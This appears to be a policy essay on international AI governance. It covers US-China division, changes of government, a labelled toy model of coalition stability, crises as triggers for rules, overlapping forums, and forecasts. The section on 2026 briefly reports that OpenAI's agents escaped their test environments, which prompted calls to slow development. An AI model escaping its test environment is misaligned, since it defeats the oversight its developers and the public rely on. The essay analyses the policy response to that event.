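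Chinese diplomats often dismiss American-led groups as "small cliques". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, expands on this complaint, accusing "some countries" of seeking strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". It blames a "zero-sum game mindset" for shrinking the room for cooperation and proposes a system centred on the United Nations instead.

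In this account the division is a policy choice that Washington could undo. The report also argues that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading, and that the countries that impose them may lose their technological lead as a result. If so, the United States might eventually drop the controls out of self-interest. But lifting them would not remove China's objection to outside inspection. A Cambridge researcher co-led the programme behind the report, but staff of Chinese institutions and of the conference wrote the text.

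### Changes of government

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, an essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Turobov (2026) warns that negotiated frameworks can collapse when relations sour or administrations change. Turobov does not predict that later governments will repair them, but by the same reasoning they could.

In climate policy, for example, negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, as Cihon and colleagues describe. This also made the agreement easy to leave, and the United States has since left, rejoined and left again as administrations changed.

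The United States supported the Seoul summit under President Biden but refused to endorse the Paris statement under President Trump. Britain also refused to endorse it under Keir Starmer, but now, under Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement on AI.

A new American president might bring back attendance, dues and friendlier language without bringing binding rules any closer, which is less than supporters of the forums hope for. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI emphasised innovation and put few binding limits on developers, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Trump's officials reject global governance more bluntly, but neither administration offered to let an international body regulate American companies.

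Domestic opinion may also change more slowly than governments do, so a president who wanted to rejoin every forum could still face sceptical voters. Natorski cites the political scientists Mansfield and Rudra, who argue that support for multilateralism has eroded in rich countries as economic losses there have accumulated.

The timing is also awkward for the UN, because the review of its AI panel and Dialogue will probably end before the next American president takes office in January 2029. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke expects the review to take place between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could use it to close both bodies, renew them or start work on a legal instrument.

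### How many members a group can lose

A simple model helps to show how much a group depends on its leading power. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Nine ordinary states each have a weight of 1, and a leader has a weight of 6. The weights stand for what each country brings, such as markets, computing power and expertise. Every member gains half the group's total weight and pays a cost of 4, while outsiders gain nothing:

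net gain per member = (total weight ÷ 2) − 4

Membership is worthwhile if the total weight is above 8, and members break even at exactly 8.

| Ordinary members left | Net gain with the leader | Net gain without the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

If the leader stays, seven ordinary members can leave before the rest would do better outside the group, compared with only one if the leader leaves. The leader's departure does not end the group, which is consistent with the fact that most organisations that have lost a powerful member have survived.

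This bears on proposals for "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada and India to cooperate without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that these countries increasingly see the need to do so. In the model, nine of them benefit from cooperating only if nearly all stay. A less demanding commitment would be much safer. If the burden fell from 4 to 2, five of the nine could leave before the others lost out. A middle-power group would therefore do better to begin with a modest step, such as sharing incident reports, than with demanding rules.

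The result changes if outsiders receive the same gain as members without contributing, as they might if common rules made AI safer everywhere. In the full group, an ordinary member has a net gain of 3.5. If it left, the remaining weight would be 14 and it would gain 7. The leader would also do better outside, with 4.5 instead of 3.5. Each country therefore has a reason to leave and benefit from the others' membership, which economists call free riding, although all would be worse off if everybody left.

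The full group can hold together if outsiders get no more than half of what members gain, because ordinary members then have no reason to leave. Without the leader, that limit falls to one eighth. A group of smaller countries therefore has a strong incentive to keep its benefits to itself, even if it did not set out to form a bloc.

The model can also represent the disagreement about causes. If the leader gained more than 3.5 from keeping its technology to itself, it would stay out, as the structural explanation predicts. But a new government might value that control less and rejoin, even if the technology had not changed. The model leaves out bargaining, threats and differences in the burdens countries bear, and it assumes one leading power while AI has two, so its exact thresholds are only illustrative.

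### A crisis as a way out

A crisis could raise the gains from cooperation. If those gains doubled in the model, the group without a leader could lose five members instead of one. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want such a crisis, but they think rapid progress on AI rules may be impossible until the harm from inaction becomes too great. They examine three earlier crises.

In 2008 banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at about the same time. Experts understood how the crisis spread, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, turned an older body into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the stricter bank rules known as Basel III. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

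The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, locking files and demanding payment in bitcoin. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. An independent researcher stopped the attack by buying a web domain. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks. The attack helped clarify that states should treat hospitals as off limits, but it led to few new international arrangements because no institution had the authority or a plan.

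COVID-19 was far deadlier, with more than seven million officially recorded deaths, yet it produced few lasting international arrangements. Governments argued over the virus's origin, many people distrusted experts, and the World Health Organization was already weak. The Pandemic Agreement that followed contains no binding guidance on important matters such as sharing vaccines fairly.

The scale of the harm therefore does not determine the response. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules under four conditions:

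- The problem is clear and hard to deny.
- It hurts all the major powers about equally.
- It occurs in a field where people trust technical experts.
- Institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

They recommend preparing now by setting up emergency hotlines, ways to shut down dangerous models and a formal crisis role for AI safety institutes. Governments could also draft agreements in advance. An American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before governments adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

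Three cases chosen for their variety give little indication of how often this works. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that decades of climate damage have not produced an adequate response. Their argument is also hard to disprove, because anyone can explain a weak response afterwards by saying the crisis was too small or one of the conditions was missing.

Drafting an agreement before a crisis is also difficult because governments must first agree on its main duties and how to enforce them, which they cannot do at present. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that countries will discuss a draft more freely if they do not yet have to adopt it. This seems right for a narrow subject such as incident reports, but China and the United States would probably object to a draft that required inspections, as they do now.

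The crisis argument also gives governments a reason to maintain unproductive forums, because a body that still has staff, records and contacts could quickly become useful in a crisis. The G20 had existed for years before the 2008 financial crisis made it important.

A crisis could also deepen the rivalry. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urges people to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to use it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the contest with Beijing. If the United States and China blamed each other for an incident, both might tighten their controls.

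### Many forums instead of one

Some researchers do not see the existence of many forums as a sign of failure. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues asked whether AI would be better governed by a regime complex of overlapping institutions or by one central organisation, and found that the history of trade and environmental agreements does not clearly favour either.

A central body can save money, avoid contradictory rules and have more influence. The World Trade Organization, for example, became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Small countries can also keep track of one organisation more easily than ten.

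But central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The founders of a central body also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules, because strict rules keep some countries out. If the body fails, it can discredit later, better proposals. Cihon and colleagues therefore warn against locking in a badly designed institution, which could be worse than fragmentation.

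Having many forums also makes forum shopping easier. Governments can move an issue to another venue, abandon an organisation, create a new one or work in several at once so that the forums compete. Britain wants the G20 to take up severe AI risks, which the AI summits dropped. The United States is leaving UNESCO and has set up Pax Silica. China has founded its own organisation while also promoting the UN.

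Powerful countries are best placed to move talks from one forum to another. Rich states moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development body, first to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker groups have occasionally succeeded too. Campaigners frustrated with slow talks on landmines helped to secure a ban through a separate treaty. A government can also choose a powerless forum to satisfy voters without accepting any limits.

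Kerry and colleagues are more optimistic about this arrangement. They compare it to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails, and expect networked cooperation to remain the only form that can keep up with AI. Different forums can try different methods, and governments can see which ones work. The comparison has limits, because companies and governments all lose something when networks cannot connect, while a country with a powerful AI model may gain by denying others access to it.

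Backup forums also help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose five forums each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five depend on one government that has a 20% chance of withdrawing, the chance is 1 in 5. AI forums fall in between. The UN Dialogue met without American support, but the OECD, UNESCO and the UN have all relied heavily on American dues.

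*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), from the Bennett School, offers evidence that governments want similar things even when they do not negotiate together. The study covers 327 documents on AI, dated 2015 to 2024, from the African Union, the G20, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The researchers used a language model to help sort the documents by theme and checked the quotations themselves. All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, climate policy and gender equality.

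The project has analysed 1,041 documents, including those from an earlier study of bodies such as the UN, the OECD and NATO. Turobov reports that the forums often pursue the same goal by different means. For example, to make AI decisions open to challenge, APEC emphasises having human officials authorise a system before use, while ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov calls this "functional equivalence" and expects it to survive political turbulence because it doesn't depend on any single agreement.

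Different rules can serve the same purpose, so governments could recognise each other's safeguards without first copying each other's laws. But shared themes in official documents are weak evidence of cooperation, since almost any government would list education and work among its priorities. The documents also do not show whether people in any of these regions can challenge an AI decision in practice.

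The G20's recent record is evidence against the claim that its cooperation on AI is durable. Turobov wrote in July 2026 that each presidency had strengthened a shared framework and that the G20 had worked to shield AI from geopolitical tension. By then the United States had boycotted one summit, dropped climate change and inequality from the agenda, and kept South Africa out of meetings. Two months later, ministers weakened their support for the 2019 AI principles.

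### After the incidents of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 were an early test of all four explanations. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

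The structural explanation has held up well so far. Ministers at Chapel Hill left the escapes out of their texts, and the United States told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The planned American-Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents is an exception, but it does not limit what either country can build. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact will be a harder test because it includes independent checks on how developers manage risk. If Washington and Beijing both accepted meaningful outside checks in November 2027, the structural explanation would need revising. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs both powers to support them.

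The evidence on changes of government is mixed. Britain changed its policy under a new prime minister, but Burnham announced the change after the escapes, so either the new leadership or the escapes could explain it. The United States has moved a little without a change of president. The administration that rejected the Paris statement endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later and then agreed to the incident channel with China.

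The escapes met only some of the conditions for a productive crisis. People could identify the cause, and cybersecurity has respected experts. But the known damage was limited and did not fall equally on the major powers, and no international body had a tested procedure for an AI agent that crosses borders. If the WannaCry case is a guide, national measures should follow more easily than international ones. Britain fits this pattern so far. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the government plans new cybersecurity reviews and legislation alongside the Manchester Compact.

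Supporters of having many forums can point to the number of responses. The UN's scientific panel published a brief, the Security Council held a meeting, and six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call. No single government could have blocked all of these. But no arrangement yet requires both American and Chinese developers to report an escape to every country it affects.

Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents. The OECD already collects some of the data this would need. The World Internet Conference used OECD data to report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, though part of the increase probably reflects greater press attention. The conference is a Chinese-led body that wants a UN-centred system, yet it was willing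 to rely on figures from an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

### Forecasts, advocacy and surveys

Much of the writing on this subject mixes predictions with recommendations. Elizabeth Cousens, who heads the United Nations Foundation, says demand for international coordination is growing, according to GZERO Media's *Is the world moving toward a global agreement on AI governance?* (2026). The number of governments discussing AI supports her statement, but it is not a forecast that they will agree, and her organisation exists to support the UN. António Guterres's request for a framework within a year is a goal rather than a forecast.

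Cihon and colleagues predicted in 2020 that fragmentation would "likely persist" for now, and it has. The prediction was cautious and had no end date, so it would have been difficult to get wrong.

Wilkinson and colleagues predicted in March 2026 that decision-makers would pay more attention to AI within 24 months. That happened within about six months. They also describe binding global measures to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis as "decades away at best". They do not explain this estimate, which is hard to reconcile with their main argument that a well-prepared response to a crisis could bring rapid and binding change.

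Oweke gives the clearest short-term forecast. He told Stokel-Walker that the calls to slow down would create political pressure but were unlikely to change anything significant at the UN soon, because its AI bodies already have their mandates. He helped create those bodies, so he had more reason to exaggerate their prospects than to play them down. He does expect leading AI companies to engage more with the UN.

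Over the longer term, Oweke expects exclusive clubs to keep control of AI governance and incompatible national rules to multiply if the UN effort fails. More than eighty countries are already working on AI strategies or laws. He also saw early signs that the 2027 Geneva summit would return to safety and security, but the Swiss minister in charge has described attracting investment as its main goal.

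None of these forecasts comes with a probability, and regular surveys could help make them more precise. Cihon and colleagues proposed asking experts and practitioners how far the principles and outputs of different forums conflict, whether the forums are taking steps to complement each other, and whether they are filling gaps on their own. Researchers could compare the answers with the forums' documents and with data on how the forums are connected. The OECD or a UN coordinating board could then review the results regularly.

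Such a survey would be more useful if it asked for the probability of specific events, such as that the United States will rejoin UNESCO by 2032, or that it and China will both allow outside testing of their most advanced models. A general question about whether governments will remain divided could get the same answer from somebody who blames President Trump and somebody who blames the economics of chips. Somebody who thinks the division depends on who is in government should consider a return to UNESCO fairly likely if they expect a change of policy in Washington. If they think the division is structural, they should give a low probability to both countries allowing outside testing, whoever is president.
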